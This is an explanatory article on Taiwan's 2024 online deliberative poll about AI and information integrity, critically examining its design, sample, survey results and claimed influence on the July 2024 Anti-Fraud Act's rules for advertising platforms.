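# Taiwan's 2024 Deliberative Poll on AI and Information Integrity, and Its Link to the Law on Scam Ads

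## Origins and design of the poll, May 2023 to March 2024

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met in online video groups for an afternoon to discuss how large internet platforms should use artificial intelligence (AI) to keep information accurate and trustworthy. The event was a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of people before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) commissioned the poll, and the science, technology and society institute at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (the NYCU team) ran it with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

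The poll is known mostly for its link to a law passed after it. In July 2024 Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act (the Anti-Fraud Act), which made platforms accountable for the scam ads they carry. Many of those ads used deepfakes, realistic images, voices or videos of celebrities that scammers had made or altered with AI. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the poll, has since linked the poll closely to the law. Tang later said that the ministry held the poll in response to the harm fraudulent ads were doing, but the planning documents support a less direct link.

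### The Alignment Assemblies

MODA counted the poll among its Alignment Assemblies, a name it took from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP is an American non-profit funded by grants from the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and others, according to CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024). Divya Siddarth, a former social scientist at Microsoft, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, launched CIP in August 2022.

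An Alignment Assembly is the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) term for a process in which the public helps decide how to develop or govern AI. CIP's founders made the case for it in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. They argued that, by default, technologists decide how to build a technology, investors decide what to build, and regulators deal with the damage afterwards. In their view, AI spreads too fast and into too many uses for societies to spend decades litigating its harms. CIP therefore wanted to put public views directly before AI companies and policymakers within months. It named Tang as one of the five members of the assemblies team, so the minister was involved in the programme before the ministry joined it.

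The term "alignment assembly" describes an event's purpose but does not specify its procedure, such as how participants are chosen or how long they talk. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page, for example, lists both a ranking of AI risks by the American public, made with OpenAI, and a set of principles for a language model that about a thousand Americans wrote with Anthropic.

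The first exercise took place around the Summit for Democracy in March 2023. Tang recalled it in a conversation with British officials and consultants on 9 May 2024, transcribed in a public archive of Tang's meetings (archive.tw, 2024). Tang said delegates to the summit broadly agreed that information integrity had to come first, because a society that loses the ability to coordinate cannot deal with any other problem AI brings. If Tang's recollection is right, delegates were already discussing the subject of the 2024 poll a year earlier.

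The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) became an official partner on 25 May 2023. It announced that it would look for public consensus on the needs and risks of AI, first through a public call for ideas, named an "Ideathon", and then through workshops (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2023).

### The 2023 workshops

That first Taiwanese round was very different from a national poll. It began on Polis, a tool that lets people vote on one another's short statements and groups voters with similar views. By 1 August 2023, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes, the organisers report in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. A centre at National Chengchi University then ran two face-to-face workshops, in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. The workshops drew 95 people in total, who were divided among six tables by topic: the government's own use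 of AI, legal supervision, identifying information, open data, intellectual property, and effects on education and human thinking.

Most of the 95 participants had volunteered through the Ideathon, and the rest were experts invited by the ministry. More than 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design, and over 87 per cent were under 50. The organisers thought this mix acceptable for setting an agenda but advised more attention to representativeness next time.

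Participants worried about whether workers or employers would gain from the labour that AI frees up, about recognising false information, and about relying on AI to think. One of the two workshops strongly recommended compulsory marks on AI-made work. On Polis, 95 per cent of the 145 people who voted on the statement agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources. It was the minister, Tang, who raised fraud, warning in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues* that criminals were using AI to impersonate faces and voices. Tang later named impersonation as one of the main harms raised in the 2023 round. The workshops' published conclusions described a more general problem of telling true information from false.

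MODA planned to use the discussions to adjust a Taiwanese language model. Tang has called the product a "constitutional document", meaning a set of principles for the model to follow.

In the archive.tw conversation, Tang explained that the ministry changed its method for 2024 because the problem had reached a different stage. In Tang's account, nobody knew in 2023 what people thought about AI, so an open-ended process suited the task, and meeting in person brought out more nuance. By 2024 the harm was familiar. Legislators were public figures whom scammers could impersonate, so they did not need more nuance about impersonation, and a quick process to find the points of widest agreement was enough. But Tang gave this explanation after the government had drafted its anti-fraud bill, and it matches the bill better than it matches the questions participants received.

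### What CIP did in 2024

No published account shows CIP running or designing the 2024 poll. *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), names four organisers: the ministry's Administration for Digital Industries, the NYCU team, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (a large Taiwanese research body) and Stanford. It mentions CIP only as background, as the partner MODA had joined the year before. Stanford's short notice does not mention CIP.

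CIP's records also suggest, though weakly, that it contributed only the name and the earlier partnership. Its page of assemblies lists one process with MODA, from 2023, but the list is headed "2023 Roadmap" and so may not cover 2024. The table in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Roadmap* lists the same single process with MODA, but CIP published that document in the month of the poll, perhaps too early to include it. The *Roadmap* recommends Stanford's discussion platform as a model for wider use, but this is general advice and does not show that CIP took part in the Taiwanese poll.

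### The AI Evaluation Center and the choice of subject

The ministry also had a more immediate reason for the poll. On 6 December 2023, MODA had founded the AI Evaluation Center with the Industrial Technology Research Institute to test AI products, beginning with large language models. The center's staff had drawn up ten test items from American, European and international standards. Some qualities on such a list, like accuracy, can be tested automatically only after someone has decided what ordinary users should be able to expect.

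The poll was meant to help with that decision. Two MODA employees explained the plan at a Yale University forum that ran from 28 February to 1 March 2024. They told other participants that 400 citizens would deliberate on information integrity in the AI services of large platforms, and that the conclusions would go back to the AI Evaluation Center (Ho and Hsueh [何 and 薛], 2024, *出席耶魯大學(Yale University) AI治理論壇(Governing【with】AI)*). The report's account of the plan does not mention a law on advertising.

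The ministry used "information integrity" in two senses. Ho and Hsueh define it in a footnote as computer-security specialists do, as the accuracy and consistency of data while a system stores, processes and transmits them. Timmy Lin, the MODA section chief responsible for AI applications, gave the British visitors the same definition but added a broader one, citing the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online, a statement by a group of governments. In the broader sense, which fits the poll, information integrity is a state of the information environment in which people can get accurate, trustworthy and reliable information and encounter a variety of ideas. Scam ads, forged news, covert propaganda and a chatbot's invented facts all damage information integrity in this sense, and none has priority under the definition.

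### Deliberative polling

A deliberative poll starts like an ordinary one, with a random sample and a questionnaire. The organisers then give participants a booklet with the arguments on each side, divide them into small groups to discuss the arguments, and bring the groups together to question a panel of experts with differing views. At the end, participants fill in the questionnaire again. The result is the second set of answers and the change from the first.

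The case for deliberative polling starts from what economists call rational ignorance. One person's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so most people have little reason to study it. Even with an excellent sample, a conventional poll will therefore collect many views that people have hardly thought about. Open consultations attract people who care about the subject but are not representative of the population. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Stanford researchers who use the method, presents the result of a Deliberative Poll as an answer to the hypothetical question of what the whole public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions.

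The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected that if the participants change their minds, many people who did not deliberate will disagree with the outcome, and it is unclear why they should feel represented by it. The Stanford researchers reply that those people belong to the population from which the sample came, and that publicity can bring them the arguments. They also hope that many more people will one day deliberate themselves. The first reply clarifies what the result means but doesn't give outsiders a reason to accept it. This matters for how MODA used the poll. The result is an estimate of what the population would think after an afternoon's study, but Tang told the British visitors that a representative sample gave legislators confidence that it reflected the entire population.

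The NYCU team had already run two deliberative polls with Stanford, one on reaching net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 and one on responsible AI innovation. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' full report, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, dates them to 2021 and 2022. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, an entry on the case-study site Participedia, dates each a year later. Neither source explains the difference.

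### The four questions

Participants discussed four questions, which the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* and the ministry give in nearly identical words. In substance they were:

1. Should large platforms regulate themselves more strictly, or should the government supervise them more closely?
2. In what ways should the platforms apply AI to "analyze" new threats to information integrity?
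3. What should they do with AI so that their users can "maintain" information integrity?
4. How should they "enhance" the standards for information integrity with the help of AI?

None of the four was specifically about scam ads. Each had several concrete proposals under it, such as heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, labels on AI-generated posts, new test criteria for the AI Evaluation Center and a duty to disclose algorithms. The proposals MODA lists in its results do not mention advertising or any check on who pays for an ad. The ministry did consider deepfakes, but mainly as a form of false information. Its examples were forged celebrity press conferences, face-swapped photographs and fabricated government documents.

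Tang has since said that the question in the recruitment text messages was what people should do together about deepfake fraud. That is much narrower than any of the poll's four questions, which were broad enough that a participant could have spent the whole afternoon discussing news and chatbots and stayed on topic.

The wording also affected what people could conclude. Three of the questions presuppose that platforms should use AI and cover only how. The first question offers a choice between companies and government, but the questionnaire covered the responsibility of each separately, so a participant could assign "primary responsibility" to both.

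### The procedure

On 6 February 2024 a committee of seven scholars and experts met to comment on the draft reading booklet and suggest people for the expert panel. The finished booklet introduced generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) and information integrity, then set out the proposals with arguments for and against each. The team also made two videos, each about four and a half minutes long, which presented AI as both a source of convincing forgeries and a tool for detecting them.

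The ministry recruited participants by texting random phone numbers. On the day of the poll, the platform divided them into 44 groups of about ten, with separate groups for people who work in digital industries. There were two sessions. Groups watched the videos before they began, could consult the background material as they talked, and chose the two questions they most wanted to ask the experts. The organisers condensed the groups' questions into ten concerns, including how Taiwan could enforce a fine against a foreign company.

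Eight experts from fields including computer science, AI law, communication and computational linguistics answered questions, according to the full report by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). The ministry's press release puts the number at ten. Participants then completed the final survey, most of which used a scale from 0 (strongest opposition) to 10 (strongest support), and the NYCU team compared each person's answers with their earlier ones. MODA describes no control group, meaning a second sample that answers both questionnaires without deliberating. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of news in the meantime or of answering the same questions twice.

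### Software in place of a moderator

Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform ran the groups without a human moderator, mostly by managing time. Speakers join a queue and get 45 seconds each. The software also prompts people who have stayed silent, intervenes against abusive language, shows the proposal under discussion with its initial pros and cons, and produces a transcript almost immediately. At several points it polls members on whether they have covered both sides of a proposal and are ready to move on. Because the group makes these decisions, the Stanford researchers call the platform "AI-assisted". Lin's description of an AI robot at the head of the table suggests more machine judgement than that term does.

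The developers wanted to run very large numbers of groups at once. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, they realised early that they could not train thousands of human moderators. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, gave another reason at a webinar, which its organisers describe in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human* (2025). She said that even after training, some moderators add their own opinions and discourage participants from saying what they think. MODA wanted to save money and administrative work. Tang recalled that the platform cost "a couple thousand US dollars" and spared officials the work of booking rooms and reimbursing train tickets.

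*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a paper by Stanford researchers, reports that participants rate the automated platform as high as, or higher than, projects with human moderators. Those ratings come from separate projects, which may also differ in their participants and subjects. The paper also covers a large American trial on climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants in 104 groups and a control group of 661. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. The trial is good evidence that deliberation on the platform has an effect, but every group had the automated moderator, so the trial cannot show how it compares with a human one.

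In a Finnish experiment described in *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on a platform with an automated moderator. They kept the other procedures constant. They hypothesized that opinions and knowledge would change equally in all three groups, but their conference abstract reports no findings.

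Yen-Ting Hsu, a Taiwanese practitioner who spoke at the webinar with Siu, doubted that equal speaking time produces equal influence, because people with more education and confidence can make a persuasive case in 45 seconds, while others may need encouragement or another way to contribute, such as writing on sticky notes. Siu accepted that the platform could not yet detect or correct such differences. The concern applies with some force to the Taiwanese groups, where everyone had the same 45 seconds to speak but most participants had a university education and some did not.

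## The participants and their conclusions, 23 March 2024

### Recruitment

Most participants joined the poll by answering a text message. MODA sent 200,000 messages from 111, the short number that Taiwan's government uses for official texts, and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.88 per cent. Liu describes the phone numbers as randomly generated, so some may not have been in use. If so, the rate among people who saw the message was a little higher.

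Someone passed the message to Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site, where a volunteer judged it very probably genuine. The text announced an online assembly on using AI to promote reliable information and invited the reader to register by filling in a form. It contained no question about deepfakes or fraud, so if MODA asked one at this stage, as Tang recalls, it must have been on the form. The volunteer also noted that the ministry's public website linked to the same form, so people who hadn't received the text could apply too.

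MODA drew a stratified random sample from the replies, sorting people by gender, age and residence and picking at random from each category in proportion to the national population. It aimed for at least 400 people, with 53.6 per cent needing a computer or the internet at work, to match the share a government study had found among Taiwanese employees.

The NYCU team recruited some of the digital practitioners, the participants who work in digital industries, separately. It planned to find about 50 this way, enough for five groups, by sending the questionnaire to digital and news companies and sharing it on social networks. On the day there were 12 practitioner groups and 32 general ones. Tang said there were 120 practitioners, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' April 2024 transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. In the survey,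 104 people said they did digital work. Many of the practitioners may have answered the random texts, since 573 of the 1,760 replies came from digital workers.

Sources differ on the number of participants. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), by the platform's developers Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, lists 468 people with a place in at least one discussion room. MODA counted 447 who attended both sessions, 436 of whom completed both surveys. The paper also reports that participants spent a total of 582 hours in the rooms. Even if the 447 accounted for all of that time, they averaged only 78 minutes each out of two scheduled hours. Some groups may have finished early, and some people may have joined late or dropped out.

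### How closely the group matched the population

Tang has repeatedly called the participants a miniature of Taiwan. In one talk, Tang said they had the same breakdown as the population by gender, education, place of residence and occupation. This is roughly true for gender and residence, but not for education or occupation.

Of the 436 participants, 51.2 per cent were men and 48.8 per cent were women. (MODA gives the numbers as 233 and 213, which add up to 446, so the first is probably a misprint for 223.) People aged 60 or over made up 29.4 per cent. Nearly half of the participants lived in the north, and about ten lived in the east. Nobody from Kinmen or Matsu, the small islands near the Chinese coast, took part, so MODA divided their share of the sample among the other regions.

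Education was far less balanced. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, 53.6 per cent of participants had a college degree and another 34.7 per cent had a graduate degree. Only 11.7 per cent, or about 51 people, had a high school education or less, an average of just over one for each of the 44 groups.

The figures on work are even further from the target. Of the 436 participants, 404 (92.7 per cent) said their job required a computer or the internet, against a target of 53.6 per cent. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the target describes employees and the sample included people of retirement age, but this can hardly explain a gap of 39 points. People who rarely use computers were presumably less likely to answer a text about AI or to spend a Saturday afternoon in an online meeting.

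The NYCU team weighted the results using iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts how much each person's answers count until the sample matches the population on each chosen variable. MODA describes weighting only for gender, age and region, not education. If the sample had too few older southerners, a retired professor in the south could therefore count for more, and her answers would also represent neighbours who left school at fifteen.

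### How the survey measured support

MODA counted scores of 0 to 4 as disagreement, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as agreement. This makes the results easy to read but hides how strongly people felt. Someone who went from 10 to 6 still counted as agreeing, while someone who went from 6 to 5 became neutral.

The NYCU team used paired t-tests to test the changes. For each question, the test averages the change from each person's first score to their second, then compares that average with how much the changes vary from person to person. If the average is large relative to the variation, chance is an unlikely explanation. MODA did not publish the p-values, which express how often chance alone would produce a change at least as large, so readers cannot tell which changes passed the test.

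The table shows the percentage of participants who agreed with each proposal. MODA published the later figure and the change, and the earlier figure was calculated by subtracting the change from the later figure.

| Proposal | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5 | 85.3 | −3.2 |
| Government bears primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2 | 86.2 | −1.0 |
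| Heavy fines for platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 89.9 | 85.5 | −4.4 |
| Suspension of offending AI systems until reviewed and corrected | 90.4 | 83.5 | −6.9 |
| Platforms use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86 | about 89 | +2.6 |
| Platforms require users to label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2 | 89.7 | −2.5 |
| Platforms detect and label AI-generated posts automatically | 92.8 | 88.4 | −4.4 |
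| Platforms notify users who have seen misinformation and correct it | 88.8 | 82.1 | −6.7 |
| Platforms' generative AI draws on diverse sources | 92.8 | 90.1 | −2.7 |
| Platforms' generative AI relies mainly on internationally accredited information | 86.6 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Temporary suspension of users who seriously violate the standards | 91.8 | 86.9 | −4.9 |
| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1 | 55.6 | −27.5 |
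| Platforms show users how to check sources and spot AI content | 92.0 | 82.7 | −9.3 |
| Platforms provide an easy channel for reports and appeals | 90.3 | 81.9 | −8.4 |
| An independent civic group oversees fact-checking | 83.7 | 79.4 | −4.3 |

For two more proposals, MODA gave only the percentage in favour after deliberation. By then, 75.0 per cent wanted platforms to offer training to users who often encounter misinformation, and 87.9 per cent wanted the AI Evaluation Center to add test criteria for information integrity. The average score for the new test criteria, the original purpose of the poll, rose only from 8.14 to 8.19.

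### High support that mostly fell

Participants favoured every proposal in the table before deliberating, and their support for all but one fell slightly afterwards. The deliberation therefore did not create the large majorities that MODA and Tang later cited. A similar majority existed in Taiwan a year earlier, when about 90 per cent of survey respondents supported a law requiring social media companies to set up self-regulation against false information, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【2023假訊息年度大調查】對假訊息「病識感」提高!民眾期待立法但仍缺「社會共識」* (2023).

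Such support may not carry over to an actual bill. At the event where researchers presented the 2023 survey, the government minister Lo Ping-cheng recalled that the year before, a draft Digital Intermediary Services Act had failed at an early stage after opponents attacked it as a threat to free speech. The draft would have made platforms responsible for some of the content they carry.

MODA attributes the falls to views becoming "cautious rather than extreme". That is plausible for drops of a few points, and a Japanese web note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, likewise concludes that demands on platforms became milder. The average scores would show whether people had moved from 10 towards 7 or from 6 towards 4, but MODA published them for only one proposal. MODA's summary highlights the two proposals that gained support and leaves out the largest change in the survey, a 27.5-point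 fall in support for disclosing algorithms.

MODA doesn't explain that fall. The objections to disclosure may have been new to most participants. One objection is that a scammer who knows how a detection system works can design ads to get past it. The fall is the best evidence in the poll that participants reconsidered a specific proposal rather than becoming more moderate about everything.

The answers on responsibility are harder to interpret. After deliberation, 85.3 per cent of participants assigned primary responsibility to platforms and 86.2 per cent assigned it to the government, so at least 71.5 per cent must have assigned it to both. MODA's summary and Liu both cite the 85 per cent as support for stronger self-regulation, but the statement participants rated was about responsibility and didn't mention self-regulation.

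Most of the other proposals have the same weakness. Participants could support all of the fines, labels, suspensions and user education without ranking them or accepting any drawbacks. The results show that few participants objected to these measures, but give lawmakers little help in choosing among them.

### Statistical limits

A result of 85 per cent from a simple random sample of 436 people has a 95 per cent margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 436), or about 3.4 percentage points. If MODA had picked people at random from the whole population and all of them had taken part, the true figure would probably lie between 81.6 and 88.4 per cent.

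But the participants largely selected themselves. If 85 per cent of the kind of people who answer such a text favoured a measure, but only 65 per cent of everyone else did, national support would be close to 65 per cent. The poll would still show 85 per cent, with a margin of 3.4 points. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have a smaller margin but the same error. The direction of the error is also hard to guess. People who trust an official text enough to click its link may be unusually willing to give the government more power, while people who work with technology may be warier of regulating it.

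The published percentages allow a rough check on whether chance could explain the changes. MODA does not report how many people switched in each direction, so this check assumes the worst case, with as much switching as the totals allow. The standard error of the change in support for disclosing algorithms is then about 3.5 points, and the fall was nearly eight times as large. The fall in support for suspending AI systems was nearly three times its standard error. The drop of 3.2 points on platform responsibility was only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance if many people switched both ways. This calculation ignores the weighting and the influence of group members on one another, both of which would probably add uncertainty.

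Gelauff and colleagues describe a control group as the usual basis for measuring a shift in opinion. The poll had none, so even a change too large to be due to chance may not have come from the deliberation. The roughly 1,300 people who replied to the invitation but did not take part would have been a natural comparison, because they had shown a similar interest in the subject.

MODA also published no separate results for the digital practitioners, although they made up almost a quarter of the sample and talked in their own groups. It reports that they had "profound concerns" about rules and standards for AI but gives no figures to compare with the general public's. Occupation was not a weighting variable, so every percentage in the table reflects the practitioners' large share of the sample.

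A fuller analysis may still appear. Mei-Fang Fan, who led the project at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, presented a conference paper with Alice Siu in October 2024 on whether AI tools make deliberation fairer, using an online citizens' assembly as its case. Her university CV, *范玫芳特聘教授簡歷* (2025), lists no journal article on the 2024 poll. Fan and Siu published their article on attitude change in the net-zero poll about three years after that poll took place. In October 2026, Gelauff and colleagues still cited the ministry's own report as the publication for the 2024 poll.

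### Knowledge, trust and views of AI

Participants answered an average of 3.48 knowledge questions correctly before the event and 3.97 after it. After the event, more of them saw positive effects from AI, and more saw negative ones. The share who saw a positive effect on their daily life rose from 67.2 to 76.5 per cent, while the share who saw a negative effect more than doubled, from 16.1 to 34.9 per cent. The positive and negative shares for work and personal life also rose, each by between 11 and 15 points. At least some participants must have decided that AI was both helping and harming them, in line with the videos they had watched.

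The share of participants who trusted MODA also rose, from 59.0 to 68.2 per cent, and the share who trusted scholars and experts rose from 61.4 to 71.2 per cent. The share who thought their own opinion mattered in their community rose from 43.5 to 60.8 per cent. These gains are among the largest in the survey, but politeness could most easily have affected these answers, because the ministry had just hosted the participants for an afternoon.

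On the same 0 to 10 scale, participants gave the event as a whole an average of 8.00, the same score they gave the booklet and the session with experts. The small-group discussions, the core of the method, scored lowest at 7.01, and participants gave 7.04 to the statement that their group had covered the important aspects of the topic. They were happier with how the software shared out the time, giving 8.12 to the statement that members had participated relatively equally. This partly answers Hsu's worry about less educated participants, but an average is weak evidence about the minority she had in mind.

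### Recommendations and concerns

MODA also summarised what the groups had said. In its news release, the Ministry of Digital Affairs listed three outcomes:

- The public should take part in making AI policy, including rules, standards and penalties.
- Platforms should identify doubtful content and either select reliable information or offer ways to verify it, to stop "false and fraudulent information" from spreading.
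- Platforms should manage information and keep it secure, so that people can more easily choose trustworthy ones.

At the April meeting with AI companies, Tang called these points a consensus, and later said that each table had to find something everyone could live with. Gelauff and colleagues describe a different design, in which the platform's instructions encourage open-ended discussion and say participants need not agree. The three outcomes are best read as the organisers' summary of 44 conversations.

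According to the full report, some participants wanted platforms to write their own rules, guided by user feedback and international norms. Others wanted strict government standards, with more weight on prevention than on punishment. The groups were interested in certifying platforms and rating their trustworthiness, and they wanted generative AI to cite peer-reviewed research or mainstream news.

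The groups' questions to the experts were more sceptical than their survey answers. They asked how the government would judge whether AI-generated content was true, and how it could evaluate AI neutrally without suppressing free speech. They doubted that officials' technical skills could keep up with the companies'. They also asked whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules.

Tang has since described digital signatures on social media ads as the main recommendation. The nearest idea in MODA's report is a unique, anonymous digital ID for every platform user, not just advertisers. The groups leaned towards supporting it. Because the ID would have been anonymous, it would not have shown the public who had paid for an ad.

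## From the results to the Anti-Fraud Act, April to July 2024

### Rules on scam ads before the poll

Taiwan had been tightening its rules on scam ads for about a year before the poll. Scammers were buying ads that used the names and faces of famous people, such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell fake investments. In May 2023 the cabinet announced an updated anti-fraud plan with NT$1.3 billion (about US$42 million) in extra funding (Chung and Chin, 2023, *Cabinet touts NT$1.3bn to curb fraud*). The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, found in a study that public warnings had reached people 330 million times in 2023, in a country of about 23 million, and that fraud had kept growing. It cited a British argument that people can't reasonably be expected to stay alert to fraud all the time, and concluded that governments need to act at the source.

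Legislators had already started to do so. In 2023 they raised the penalties for fraud committed with deepfakes and added an article on investment ads to the law on securities consulting. Since 28 June 2023, the article's first paragraph has banned unlicensed advertisers from using the names of politicians, entertainers, financiers or other famous people to promote securities. The Taiwan High Court quotes that paragraph in a 2025 judgment, *臺灣高等法院民事判決 113年度消上字第21號*.

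The same law required platforms to remove a suspected investment scam within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 (about US$3,700) per violation, according to Chung and Chung, in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. Slides from September 2023 by the Financial Supervisory Commission, the financial regulator, describe a meeting with Meta, Google and the police on how the two companies should change the way they verified investment ads under the new article. The regulator also had industry bodies list prominent people in finance whom scammers often impersonated, so that Meta and Google could screen ads more closely.

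It is less certain that the 2023 amendment imposed joint liability, a platform's duty to compensate scam victims together with the advertiser. The paragraph the High Court quoted restricts advertisers, not platforms. But in two talks Tang described such liability as existing law. In one, Tang said parliament had passed the rule "a couple of months ago", which could refer to either year's law. In the other, Tang said Taiwan had "recently amended a law" so that a platform that ignored notice of a scam ad would owe the victim's losses. This fits 2023 better, because the Anti-Fraud Act was a new law, not an amendment. Platforms therefore probably faced joint liability for investment ads before the poll, unless Tang was being imprecise.

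The idea of making platforms pay was public by then. In an August 2023 newspaper article, Lin (2023), a doctoral student at Central Police University, urged scam victims to organise and claim compensation from social media companies.

### The meeting with AI companies on 17 April

Twenty-five days after the poll, Tang met representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tang called the meeting part of the Alignment Assembly and presented three requests as points on which participants overwhelmingly agreed, according to the transcript by the Ministry of Digital Affairs:

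- Mark interactions with generative AI clearly and cite the sources of its information.
- Temporarily suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, pending review.
- Label AI-generated images, sound and video with watermarks or signatures that show their origin.

All three correspond to items in the survey, but none concerns who pays for an ad, compensation for victims or slowing a platform's traffic. Tang did mention digital signatures while summarising the poll, but as an example of how platforms could verify that content was genuine.

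The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Max Chen of Meta supported labels and a common watermarking standard but said AI-generated content was not necessarily harmful. Meta removes content that breaks its rules whether or not AI produced it. Tang asked whether Meta would extend its watermarks and signatures to ads. Chen replied that advertisers could already disclose their use of AI and promised more information later.

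Anita Chen of Google said that YouTube had just begun to require creators to disclose realistic AI-generated or altered content. Penalties would follow later in the year, but she could not give Tang a date. Google was also putting an invisible watermark into images from its AI models, including those made with its advertising tools. Teddy Lee of OpenAI said the company banned chatbots that impersonated real people and attached information about origin to the images its software generated. Lee acknowledged that anyone could remove this information by taking a screenshot. In written comments sent after the meeting, Microsoft supported labels "in important scenarios".

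Tang also asked the companies to let the AI Evaluation Center test their language models. Google had the strongest reservations. Anita Chen said that submitting a model could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets, and that the European Union's AI Act did not require it. Google preferred to publish documents on a model's intended uses and known risks. Tang explained that the center wanted to send questions to a model shortly before its release and did not need a copy of the model. Chen said the question Google received in advance had used the words "submit the model", and she agreed to take the clarified request back to her colleagues.

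OpenAI was willing to offer access similar to that provided by its existing programme for outside researchers. Meta's representative said that anyone could download and test its Llama models, and promised to pass the center's standards to the company's chatbot team. Microsoft took no position because it licensed its language models from OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote in its full report on the poll that the companies "expressed a positive attitude" towards testing. That description is fair to OpenAI and Meta but overstates what Google and Microsoft said.

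Near the end of the discussion of platforms, Tang turned to legislation. MODA had become the regulator of large advertising platforms that week, though Tang said the meeting was not a regulatory one. Tang expected legislators to take up some of the points of agreement, and said the upcoming anti-fraud act would "incorporate some of these measures". In context, the measures were the three requests. Two of them, labeling deepfakes in ads and suspending accounts, have close counterparts in the Act. Tang thus linked the poll to the law before the cabinet had approved a bill, and the remark shows that the government was already preparing one.

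The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) was more cautious in its news release on the poll and the meeting. It promised to keep urging platforms to identify and label doubtful content, and did not mention the anti-fraud bill.

### From draft to law

The cabinet approved the bill on 9 May, 47 days after the poll, and Tang attended the press conference. The draft already required foreign platforms to have a legal representative in Taiwan and to remove scam ads when the government ordered it. Chin reports in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* that the government could limit the bandwidth of platforms that committed severe breaches, or block them. Platforms would also have to disclose their advertising clients, according to a Taipei Times editorial (2024).

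The legislature passed the bill on 12 July, 111 days after the poll, as Chung (2024) reported in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. The president promulgated it on 31 July.

The bill became stricter before it passed. According to Chin, the draft capped platform fines at NT$25 million, while the Act allows up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million). The draft reserved its heavier prison sentences for frauds of at least NT$10 million, and the Act lowered that threshold to NT$5 million. In December 2025 the legislature lowered it again, to NT$1 million, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

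Drafting probably began before the poll, although the exact date is unclear. The Act has 58 articles, with rules for banks, telephone companies, advertising platforms, payment services and online games, as well as prison terms and help for victims. Officials could hardly have drafted all of this between 23 March and 9 May. In a press release on the new laws, the Ministry of Justice (2024) wrote that it had drafted the anti-fraud package to carry out the national anti-fraud guidelines. The Control Yuan likewise places the package in a series of government measures that included two versions of those guidelines and earlier amendments to five laws.

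Despite this timing, the poll could have influenced particular articles, because a minister can add a clause to a bill late in drafting. Evidence of this could be in the bill's explanatory notes, which give the purpose of each article, or in the record of the legislature's debates. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, cites the explanatory notes repeatedly and doesn't mention the poll, but a legal guide to platforms' duties would have little reason to discuss it.

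### What the Act requires of platforms

The Act, published in the Presidential Office's *總統府公報 第 7734號* (2024), covers companies that are paid to publish ads on the platform where the public sees them. It applies only to companies above a size that MODA sets. In September 2024 MODA named four: Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service LINE. A company with no office in Taiwan must appoint a representative there to receive official documents and help it comply.

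Platforms must verify the identity of whoever places an ad and whoever pays for it. The Act lets them use digital signatures, which use cryptography to confirm who approved a message, or other methods of similar security. MODA's verification rules allow a one-time password or a match with a bank account, among other methods, if the advertiser also sends an identity document. Platforms must also write a fraud prevention plan and publish a yearly report on how they carry it out. The duties to verify and disclose advertisers' identities took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Winkler Partners.

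Each ad must be labeled as an ad and include information about the advertiser and whoever paid for it. It must also disclose any use of deepfake technology or AI to create an image of a person. The Act defines a deepfake as a technical fabrication of a person's words or actions that could make others believe they were real. The disclosure requirement applies to honest ads with AI-generated presenters as well as fraudulent ones.

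When a platform learns that an ad is fraudulent or clearly involves fraud, it must remove the ad or restrict access to it, suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period, and give the police information about the people behind the ad. If an official notice prompts the removal, the platform has 24 hours. The Act exempts platforms from liability for damage they cause by following these rules, so an advertiser suspended by mistake may have no claim.

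A platform is jointly liable only if it fails in these duties of removal, information or suspension. It then owes compensation, together with the advertiser and whoever paid for the ad, to people who lost money because they believed the ad.

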